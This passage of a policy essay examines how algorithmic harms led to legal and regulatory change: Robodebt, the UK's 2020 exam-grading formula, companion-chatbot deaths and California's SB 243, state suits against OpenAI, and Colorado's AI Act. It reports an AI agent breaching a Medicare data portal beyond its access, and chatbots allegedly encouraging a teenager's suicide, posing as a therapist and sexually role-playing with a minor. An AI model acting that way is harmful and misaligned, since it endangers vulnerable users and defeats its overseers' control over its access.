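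Publicity seems to have made more difference to compensation. Australia's second settlement paid $475 million to people who had already received refunds, and it followed an inquiry that victims and their families had helped bring to national attention. Michigan's plaintiffs had no such inquiry and settled for $20 million. MiDAS accused about a ninth as many people, which explains some of the gap, and the court's time limit explains more of it. The Australian inquiry's evidence of what officials knew may also have been more useful to Gordon Legal than any victim's account.

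Australia's government has since promised strict rules on AI after an incident with no known victims like those of Robodebt. In June 2026 an AI agent developed by OpenAI breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach in September and announced plans for an AI safety regulator about two months later, on 10 November, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications "minor" but said that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. The regulator still needed a law, as did the framework for automated decisions.

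## The 2020 exam grades in the United Kingdom

In August 2020, a formula lowered the exam grades of students in Scotland and England. In each country the affected students all found out on a single morning, whereas Robodebt's demands went out over four years. Both governments abandoned the formula within a week of publishing the results.

### Why officials calculated grades

On 18 March 2020 the British government announced that schools would close because of COVID-19 and that it was cancelling the summer exams. Students in England usually take GCSEs at 16 and A-levels at 18, and many university offers depend on A-level grades. Reforms since 2015 had made most of each grade depend on final exams, so there was little coursework to use instead. Oldroyd (2025), in *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*, told a public inquiry that neither the department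 nor the exams regulator, Ofqual, had a plan for losing a whole exam season. The health department favoured postponing the exams until September, but education officials thought this would harm disadvantaged students and delay university entry.

The simplest replacement for the exams was to ask teachers what grade each student would have got. Ofqual did this, but the teachers' grades were much higher than any normal year's results. According to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020), they would have raised the share of A*s, the top A-level grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. Suppose ten students would each get a B on a good day and a C on a bad one, and seven days in ten are good. A teacher can reasonably predict a B for each of them, but an exam would produce about seven Bs and three Cs.

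Schools also differed in how generously they predicted grades. Oldroyd recounts that some schools that normally awarded the full range of grades had submitted only A*s and As. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had directed Ofqual to standardise grades across schools and keep their distribution similar to previous years'. His officials had already warned him that lowering teachers' predictions "may lead to a high level of challenge".

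### How the model worked

Teachers ranked their students in each subject. Exam boards then worked out how many of each grade the school or college should receive and assigned them in rank order. For most classes, this calculation did not use the grades teachers had proposed.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives the formula for the share of students who should get a certain grade or higher:

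`P_kj = (1 − r_j) × c_kj + r_j × (c_kj + q_kj − p_kj)`

- `j` is the school or college, and `k` is the grade.
- `P_kj` is the predicted share of its 2020 students in the subject who get grade `k` or higher.
- `c_kj` is the share who did so in recent years.
- `q_kj` is the share one would expect in 2020 from the students' earlier exam results, if they progressed like similar students nationally.
- `p_kj` is the same expectation for the students of those recent years.
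- `r_j` is the proportion of students whose earlier results are on record, in 2020 or in the past years, whichever is lower.

The formula simplifies to `P_kj = c_kj + r_j × (q_kj − p_kj)`. It gives a college its past results, adjusted up or down if this year's group did better or worse than its predecessors in earlier exams, which for A-levels were GCSEs.

Suppose a college has 20 students taking a subject, and none of the 60 who took it there in the previous three years got an A*, so `c` is zero for that grade. If this year's group has GCSE results similar to those of the earlier groups, `q` equals `p`. The college's predicted share of A*s is then zero, so its best student gets an A, however good she is.

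Excellent GCSEs may not help her. In Ofqual's sample data, students in the top tenth nationally by GCSE results had a 36.1% chance of an A*, compared with 0.5% for those in the fifth tenth. If her class differs from earlier groups only in that she, a student in the top tenth, has replaced someone from the fifth, `q` exceeds `p` by 35.6 percentage points divided by 20, or about 1.8 points. With GCSE records for 90% of students, the predicted share of A* grades is 0.9 × 1.8, or 1.6%. One student is 5% of the class, so awarding no A* is the closest the exam board can get to 1.6%.

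Exam boards made a final adjustment to the grade boundaries so that national totals came out as intended, which could raise the grade of a student just below a boundary. They could not raise a grade based on the student's own work, because they had not seen any of it.

*Exam Results 2020* (MacNamara, 2020), an internal Cabinet Office note written a week after the reversal, says that Ofqual had considered "outliers" like her by May and concluded that it could not help them without being unfair to others. Ofqual also decided to ignore improving trends at a school. In its account of the consultation (Ofqual, 2020), 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of the model, compared with 45% of teachers' unions and representative groups.

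### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

Past results are a poor guide when only a handful of students take a subject, so Ofqual gave the smallest classes their teachers' grades. For slightly larger classes, it combined teachers' grades with the formula.

Ofqual decided how much teachers' grades counted by using the harmonic mean of the number of students in the 2020 class and the total number in the past years. The harmonic mean is an average that stays close to the smaller number. If it was below 5, teachers' grades counted fully, and if it was above 15, they did not count. Many accounts, including Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm*, simplify this rule to a cut-off of five students. The table applies the full rule to classes that had stayed the same size for four years.

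| Students in 2020 | Total in the previous three years | Harmonic mean | Weight on teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 30% |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 0% |

Private schools tend to have smaller classes and teach more of the subjects that few students take. In Latin, 72% of schools and colleges had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 8% in psychology. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 points at state comprehensives, and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often have large classes.

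Ofqual could have offset this generosity by grading large classes more severely, but it decided that this would be unfair to the students in them. The generosity therefore did not lower their grades, but it put them at a disadvantage against more generously graded students competing for the same university places.

The small-class rule also helps to explain why more students got a better grade in further maths than in maths, with their share rising from 0.2% in 2019 to 3.1% in 2020. MacNamara mentions a student with a D in maths and an A in further maths, a harder course that normally attracts the strongest mathematicians. Further maths classes are often tiny and maths classes are not, so teachers' optimistic grades were often kept in further maths but lowered in maths.

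### Stable totals and unhappy students

Exam boards released A-level results on 13 August. Of the 718,276 grades in England, 39.1% (about 281,000) were lower than the teacher's grade and 2.2% were higher. Most of the lower grades differed by one grade, but about 25,000 differed by two or more. The number of students affected was smaller, since most students take three A-levels.

The model worked well by the standard it was designed to meet. The share of grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points, whereas it would have risen by 12.5 points if teachers' grades had stood, and the proportion of students with three As hardly changed. Ofqual found no evidence of bias against any ethnic or social group. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) shows that at the top two grades, the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off students, though the reverse was true at lower grades.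 The usual charge that the formula marked down poorer students is therefore too simple, although the formula did give private schools an advantage.

Ofqual also tested the model on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the predicted grade was within one grade of the true one for more than 90% of students. But Ofqual assumed in this test that teachers had ranked everyone correctly, and it left out the smallest groups. A difference of one grade also often decides whether a student gets a university place.

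Ofqual argued that this accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary exam marking, which is less consistent than most people think. But a student whose exam is marked harshly can ask for it to be marked again. In 2020 students had no exam papers to re-mark, and their grades depended partly on the results of people who had left their college before they arrived. In Tes' *SQA results day 2020* (2020), the statistician Guy Nason compared the similar Scottish system to a driving test, and said that whether a driver passes should not depend on what has been happening in the driver's town.

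### Scotland went first

The Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA) published its results on 4 August. Its model moderated teachers' estimates using past results, rank orders and prior attainment, as SQA's *2020 Qualifications* (2020) explains. Figures obtained by the education magazine Tes show that the SQA lowered the estimated grades for 25% of entries from state schools and 12.9% of those from private schools, about 121,000 entries in all. At St Paul's, a Catholic secondary school in Glasgow, it lowered more than half of the teachers' estimates, according to Tes' *Revealed*.

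On 11 August John Swinney, the deputy first minister, apologised and ordered the SQA to award teachers' estimates instead. Students whose grades the SQA had raised could keep them (SQA's *Attainment Statistics (August) 2020 Revised Notes* (2020)). England's results were due two days later.

### Five days in England

On 12 August, before English students had seen their grades, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old from a London comprehensive, and the campaign group Foxglove announced a legal challenge to Ofqual's model. Statewatch's *UK legal action threatened over algorithm used to grade teenagers' exams* reproduces the announcement, which called on the government to follow Scotland's example.

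Ofqual published the technical details of the model for the first time on 13 August, the day the results came out. Critics then attacked the model, first for benefiting private schools and later for its treatment of outliers.

On 14 August Parfitt-Ford's lawyers sent Ofqual a formal letter, the step before a lawsuit. FE Week's *Legal action threat over A-level results fiasco* reported that his petition had more than 135,000 signatures that morning and that the Equality and Human Rights Commission had warned it might intervene. The Good Law Project, another campaign group, announced a second challenge. The headline of Dickens's *From all Bs to Es* suggests that the grades of one of the six students in that challenge had fallen from Bs to Es.

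Over the weekend students protested in London, and Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours. Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests* describes officials and advisers in the education department gathered round a flip chart that read "U-turn – what we are going to do?" On Monday 17 August Williamson announced that students would get their teachers' grades. Students whose calculated grade was higher could keep it (Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020)).

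### Whether the names mattered

Jessica Johnson, a student at Ashton Sixth Form College near Manchester, became the best-known victim. In 2019 she had won the Orwell Youth Prize for *A Band Apart* (Johnson, 2019), a story about a future in which an algorithm sorts students into bands by background. A year later, she told journalists that she had fallen into her own story after a lowered grade put her place at the University of St Andrews at risk.

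But CAMRI's *Orwell Youth Prize Winning Story predicts A-Level results fiasco* (2020) dates her interviews with BBC Breakfast and Channel 4 News to 19 August, two days after the government had given way. Her case can't have been an important cause of the reversal, though it gave the affair a memorable story afterwards. Ashton Sixth Form College's *Orwell Youth Prize Winner waits for university decision* (2020) reports that St Andrews confirmed her place.

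Parfitt-Ford came forward early enough that he could have influenced the reversal, but he was not a victim in the same sense. He had received the grades his teachers predicted, The Canary reported, and said he was acting for friends who had not. His lawyers argued, among other things, that the model broke data protection law by profiling individuals (ITPro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges*). Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* presents the reversal as evidence of the law's power. That may be partly right, because a government that expects to lose in court has a reason to settle quickly. But no judge ruled on the argument, and Scotland had reversed its decision before Parfitt-Ford announced his challenge.

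The events before results day are stronger evidence that named cases alone did not persuade ministers to act. Jon Coles, who ran a large group of schools, wrote to the education department in June and met Williamson on 15 July. According to Tes, Coles told the Covid inquiry that he had warned of serious unfairness to hundreds of thousands of young people, and that Williamson had replied that it was too late to act. Williamson did not recall saying this.

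On 31 July Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment, which runs an exam board, told officials that his team had identified between 400 and 4,000 high-performing students whom the model would disadvantage. He suggested giving their names to universities so that admissions staff could treat them more carefully. The department passed the message to Ofqual, and officials decided to rely on appeals. MacNamara calls that the wrong decision. It was already settled which students would be harmed, as in Small and Loewenstein's experiment, where givers had drawn the loser's number before deciding what to share. But the public did not know who the students were, and the students did not yet know what would happen to them.

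On 13 August, hundreds of thousands of families learned of their loss at once. They could compare the calculated grade with the teacher's, and many had only days to save a university place. This fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than a wrongful arrest does, because the harm was sudden and the public and policymakers learned of it at the same time. Every MP was likely to have angry constituents, and most people knew an affected student, so public attention did not depend on a single famous case.

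The remedy was also unusually easy. Ministers already had the teachers' grades in a database and could substitute them without asking the Treasury for compensation money or Parliament for a new law. The number of victims probably mattered more than whether the public knew any of them by name, but the same number might have waited much longer for a remedy that cost the government money.

### The International Baccalaureate

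The International Baccalaureate, which offers a diploma through schools around the world, faced a similar dispute that summer. It too cancelled its exams and calculated grades from coursework, teachers' predictions and schools' past records. It released results to more than 170,000 students in early July, and many complained that their grades were far lower than they had expected.

In August, Norway's data protection authority gave notice that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades. In its view, using a school's history to grade a student was unfair and produced inaccurate personal data. The organisation raised many grades on 17 August, the same day England reversed its own grades. The regulator could challenge the method for everyone it affected without first finding a student whose case would attract sympathy.

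### Who bore the cost of the remedy

At least 37.7% of A-level grades in England were now A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. That is about 90,000 more top grades than students would have received at the 2019 rate. Students whose teachers had followed the instructions strictly were among those who lost out, because they now competed with students whose teachers had given them the benefit of the doubt, and nobody would adjust for the difference. The strictly graded students could not know what grades a more generous school would have given them.

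Universities had made more offers than they had places, expecting some applicants to miss their grades. After 17 August, many more applicants met their conditions. The government lifted its temporary cap on student numbers and later its limits on places in medicine, but it could not add lecture halls and hospital placements within a month. Some universities, including Durham, offered students money to defer for a year, which could leave fewer places for the following year's applicants.

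Students on vocational courses also had to wait. Pearson, the exam board responsible for BTECs, decided at the last moment to withdraw the results due on 20 August and regrade them in line with A-levels and GCSEs. BTEC students had received much less attention than those taking A-levels.

Oldroyd explains that officials had feared employers and universities would compare students from different years without knowing whose grades were inflated. In 2021, when teachers again decided grades, 44.8% of A-level grades across the UK were A or above. Ofqual brought results back close to the 2019 standard in 2023, so students that year had to do better work than the 2021 students to get the same grade. These effects do not make the reversal wrong, because keeping the calculated grades would have left thousands of students with results that nobody could justify to them. But the reversal moved much of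 the unfairness onto students in other years, who could not see it.

### What rules followed

The reversal changed how grades were awarded in 2021 more than it changed the law. North Edinburgh News' *Education agencies to be reformed* reports that Scotland promised to use neither an algorithm nor schools' past performance that year. England also relied on teachers to decide grades. Ministers had not prepared this alternative in good time. A 2021 report on the government's handling of schools, described by Tes, calls the refusal to make contingency plans for 2021 "the most unforgivable aspect of what happened".

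In March 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, published a review of the models used across the UK. It concluded that the teams had worked hard in very difficult circumstances but had not fully explained the models' limits and uncertainty to the public. The review's lessons for public bodies were not binding. Scottish ministers commissioned an independent *Rapid Review of National Qualifications Experience 2020*, and a 2025 law replaced the SQA with a new body. The exams contributed to that decision, as did long-standing complaints about the SQA and a wider review of Scottish schooling.

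The UK government launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies use it to publish a short description of an algorithm, with technical details of its data, its purpose and the role of human staff. The standard was voluntary at first, but in 2024 the government made it compulsory for central departments through policy rather than law.

The exams may have helped to get the standard adopted, but it came from a study of algorithmic bias that began before the pandemic. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, finished that study in November 2020 and recommended a transparency duty. The standard is also poorly suited to preventing this kind of harm. Ofqual had published its aims in April 2020, its main decisions in May and the full formula in August, in far more detail than a transparency record needs. It released the technical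 details too late for outsiders to correct the model, and officials who already knew about the outliers did nothing. A duty to test the model on individual cases and publish the results before awarding any grades would have addressed the problem more directly.

No British law created such a duty, although the EU's AI Act lists exam scoring as high-risk. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead gave organisations in the UK more freedom to make important decisions by software alone. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them ask for a human review. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry may yet recommend something stronger. Boris Johnson, prime minister in 2020, told it in October 2025 that the algorithm had not worked, the BBC reported. The inquiry published its seventh report, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, in November 2026, but had yet to publish its findings on the exams.

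## Teenagers' deaths and the laws on companion chatbots

The benefits systems and exam formulas made decisions about people who had not chosen to use them. Chatbots, by contrast, are consumer products, and many of the people they are said to have harmed had turned to them for company. A companion chatbot is an AI program that talks in a human-like way and can keep up something like a friendship or romance over many conversations. Keesing and Sunderland (2025), who work for the advocacy group Issue One, cite a finding by Common Sense Media that 72% of teenagers had used one at least once. In the United States, much of the debate about regulating these products has centred on the deaths of two boys.

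### What the two families allege

Sewell Setzer III, from Florida, died by suicide in 2024, aged 14. That autumn his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, a platform on which users talk to invented characters. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which held a licence to its technology. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that a chatbot had presented itself as Sewell's romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist, and had engaged him in sexual role play. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, it never referred him to a person who could help, and that on the night he died it encouraged him to "come home" to it.

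Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August. In *Written Testimony*, his father, Matthew Raine (2025), told the same subcommittee that Adam began using ChatGPT for homework and came to treat it as his closest companion. He said its replies encouraged Adam to hide his distress from his family and helped him plan his death. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did.

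OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. Both sides' counts can be right, because a message that gives a helpline number may also mention suicide. Neither count shows what would have happened if Adam had never used ChatGPT.

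### What the courts have decided

In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She allowed the claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability, but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent company, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

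Character.AI's maker had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the suit because users have a right to receive a chatbot's words. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the words were speech, and left the question open for a later stage. The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The Tech Justice Law Project, which campaigns for such lawsuits, nevertheless presents the ruling as a rejection of the company's argument. Conway also made no finding about why Sewell died, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties later settled on confidential terms, and no jury or appeal court considered the case.

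The suits against OpenAI have moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death cases and paused them until a trial judge could take over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits over suicide and other self-harm. Lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In December the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. One of the parents, Charbel Habib, lives in Lebanon and lost his 15-year-old son, Mathias (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

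### How SB 243 came about

California's legislators acted before any court had decided whether a chatbot had caused a death. When Detroit changed its rules, by contrast, it was already clear that police had arrested the wrong man.

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, on 30 January 2025, according to *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. He did so a few months after Garcia sued and more than two months before Adam died, so Adam's case cannot explain why he introduced the bill, though it may have helped the bill pass. In August, after learning of Adam's death, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the need for safeguards. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate passed it by 33 to 3 the next day. Adam's parents testified in Washington five days after the Senate vote,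 too late to influence either chamber's decision.

Lawmakers cited the cases. Padilla's statement on the signing, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, names both boys and says that Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings. The legislature's analysis, *Senate Third Reading* (2025), describes the bill as "author-sponsored", which in California means that Padilla himself, not an outside group, was its official sponsor. Garcia therefore supported a legislator who was already acting as the policy entrepreneur.

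Other events could also have influenced the vote. On 25 August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites internal documents in which Meta had authorised its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". Those documents described a policy and did not identify any child. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* attributes chatbot bills in seven states to a change in views of AI, spurred by cases like Garcia's. But the centre was involved in the litigation and has an interest in showing that the lawsuits worked.

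The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that New York passed a law on AI companions before SB 243, with similar rules on transparency and safety. Padilla's office nevertheless calls SB 243 the first law of its kind in the country. New York acted in May 2025, three months before Adam's case became public, so of the two cases only Sewell's could have influenced its law. Sewell had lived in Florida, so both states started work on their laws without a publicly known local victim. This is only weak evidence against his influence, because his story had been national news.

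Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing California's law on frontier models. The same day he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or sexual conversations. Newsom argued that such broad limits could amount to a total ban on children using these tools. Supporters of both bills could cite the same victims, so the victims' stories cannot explain why only one bill became law. The cost to companies is a more likely reason.

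Senator Josh Hawley, who had chaired the September hearing, introduced the GUARD Act with Senator Richard Blumenthal six weeks later. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, calls the hearing American lawmakers' first major one on chatbot safety. The parents' stories helped put the subject on the federal agenda, though getting a bill through both chambers takes much more than sympathetic testimony.

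### Whether the rules match the harm

SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every operator to maintain a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as the 988 line in the United States. Operators must publish details of the protocol. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

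The table compares what the two parents told the Senate with what the act requires.

| What the parent alleges | What SB 243 requires |
|---|---|
| The chatbot never referred Sewell to someone who could help | Referral to a crisis service |
| ChatGPT showed Adam helpline details but went on discussing suicide with him | A protocol to prevent such content, with no standard for how well it must work |
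| A chatbot engaged Sewell in sexual role play | For known minors, reasonable measures against sexual images and against directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct |
| A chatbot presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist | Nothing about professional licences, though a chatbot that could pass for human must be labelled as AI |
| The company refused to let Garcia read her son's last messages | Nothing |

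The referral rule closely matches Sewell's case. Adam's case suggests a referral may not be enough, since both his father and OpenAI say ChatGPT had given him one. After the signing, Garcia said a companion chatbot would no longer "be able to speak to a child or vulnerable individual about suicide". The act doesn't guarantee this, because it requires a company to have a protocol, which can fail.

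The reminders fit the cases less well. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind the user, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Garcia cited reports that people average more than two hours a day on Character.AI, but a user who spreads that time over several conversations may never see a reminder. The rule could apply to someone who talks to a chatbot through the night. However, a user can become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine, and nothing in Raine's testimony suggests that Adam mistook ChatGPT for a person.

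An operator has these extra duties only for users it "knows" are minors, and the act does not require it to check anyone's age. A 14-year-old who claims to be 20 may therefore get only the protections adults get. Garcia asked Congress for age checks and safety testing, but SB 243 requires neither. Character.AI went further than the act later in 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company was facing several lawsuits at the time, which may have influenced it more than the legislature did.

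Under SB 243, adults get the crisis protocol but not the reminders or the limits on sexual content. Yet Fortune (2025) reports that lawyers sued OpenAI on behalf of seven people in a single day in November 2025, and six of them were adults. Four of the seven had died by suicide. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist whom Padilla's office quotes in support of the bill, mentions serious harm and deaths among elderly people with cognitive impairment and people with delusional disorders. SB 243 does not address chatbots that reinforce delusions unless the conversation turns to suicide or self-harm. New York's reminders, unlike those in SB 243, apply to users of every age.

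SB 243's coverage of general assistants is also uncertain. The act defines a companion chatbot as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. ChatGPT can serve all these purposes, but people also confide in it, so it probably falls within the definition. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises that the act could cover some chatbots that were not designed purely for social use. If a court reads the definition more narrowly, the act might not cover ChatGPT, which Adam used.

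### What the numbers can and cannot show

California's legislators voted on SB 243 before OpenAI published its estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent. Two weeks after Newsom signed the bill, the company estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

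OpenAI's 0.15% estimate does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because the company counted conversations and did not track what happened to users afterwards. Some users were probably in danger before they opened the app. ChatGPT's replies may have led some to call a helpline, made others worse and had no effect on the rest. To measure these effects, researchers would have to compare how similar people fared with and without a chatbot, or with versions that responded differently.

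The count is also uncertain, because any method of detecting something so rare will produce false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who had shown no such signs, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million people counted would be false alarms. The software would also miss people who hid their intentions. The weekly figures cannot be added up to give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

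Raine cited a different number to the Senate, an estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then take their own lives. Altman reached this figure in an interview by taking a tenth of the roughly 15,000 people worldwide who die by suicide each week, because about a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT. The calculation assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else and that those who die had discussed it with the chatbot. The result would be 1,500 even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Raine told the senators that OpenAI knows who these people are, but Altman's figure does not come from the company's user records.

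From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the state will publish the figures. The reports will not show whether anyone contacted the service. The figures will also be hard to interpret, because a company will report more referrals if it gets better at recognising distress and none if it misses every crisis.

### The states sue OpenAI

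Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). The suit followed two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes (Fortune, 2026). SB 243 would have done little about those cases because it has no rules on violence against other people.

Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly charge that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the alleged harms, which include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and collecting children's data without proper consent. The states brought the suits mainly under consumer protection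 law. A state can generally win such a case by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular death, which is what makes the families' suits so difficult. This approach also lets the states act for adults and for people who do not know they were misled.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children, such as parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that it wants policies that apply to the whole industry. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the company also says that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. A few teenagers could still be using it very heavily. If 99 teenagers in 100 spent ten minutes a day on it and one spent eight hours, the average would be 14.7 minutes.

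The suits also address dangers beyond chatbots and children, including AI agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands would limit work on AI models that improve themselves, unless the models are proven to be aligned with human values. State officials are thus using cases about harm to identified children to seek a legal duty to guard against a danger that has no victims yet. No court has granted these demands, and a judge may doubt that they belong in a consumer protection suit.

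The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law nationally, also opened an inquiry in September 2025 into seven companies over the harm their chatbots could do to children and teenagers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a broader investigation, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked them for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.

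### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It faced lawsuits from families and the state of Kentucky, but Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) indicates that the company also cited high costs, so the deaths are at most part of the explanation. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the company, and claimants must then share whatever money there is with its other creditors. A right to sue, such as the one in SB 243, is worth little if the company cannot pay.

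The assets for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy included users' private conversations. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the opening deal, worth $10 million, was with a company formed one day before it bid and put no privacy limits on the buyer. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), their filings described a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Jones wanted the court to halt the sale of the data and the models until it knew whether Character.AI had been entitled to collect the data.

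Millions of people in this dispute stood to lose some privacy, but none of them could yet point to an injury. Their objections still seem to have had some effect within weeks. In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval, and that the accounts and data of under-18s would not be transferred. Adults' conversations would still go to the new owner.

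## Colorado's AI Act and harms spread over many people

People rejected by discriminatory hiring, housing or lending software rarely learn why, so campaigns seldom have a victim to name. Colorado passed a law about such software in May 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes it as the broadest measure any American state had enacted on how businesses use AI in important decisions. The law never took effect, and the legislature replaced it with a weaker one two years later.

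### What the 2024 act required

The act covered AI systems that make, or play a substantial part in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system unlawfully treats people worse, or produces worse results for them, because of a characteristic such as race, age or disability.

According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), companies that developed or used such systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. A company using a system had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and check every year that the system was not discriminating. If it discovered discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. A court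 would presume that a company meeting the act's requirements had taken reasonable care, unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. This suits harms that victims cannot see, because an attorney general can investigate a company without waiting for an injured person to complain.

The bill had no central victim. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, worked with legislators in Connecticut on common wording that other states could copy. He told a committee that the aim was "a framework for accountability", The Colorado Sun reported. At the same hearing Michael Boucher, the founder of a local company, complained that the bill regulated "means that might do harm, rather than the harms that are actually done", a description that would fit any duty imposed before harm occurs.

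The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses who spoke at the House committee's hearing on 4 May 2024. One supported the bill as it stood, 11 wanted amendments, four opposed it and one was neutral. Fifteen represented organisations. None is listed as a person harmed by an algorithm, though the record leaves out what the witnesses said, so one may have described somebody's lost job or home. The bill still passed both chambers within four weeks of its introduction. Colorado's legislators did not need a victim in order to act, and neither did San Francisco, which banned facial recognition before anyone knew of a wrongful arrest.

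### Delay and replacement

Business groups fought the act from the start. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the governor, Jared Polis, to veto it, according to a summary by the lobbying firm BGR (2024). Polis, a former technology entrepreneur, signed it "with reservations" and asked legislators to amend it, the radio station KYGO reports. Legislators could not agree on revisions, so in a special session in August 2025 they postponed the start of the act's duties from February 2026 to the end of June 2026.

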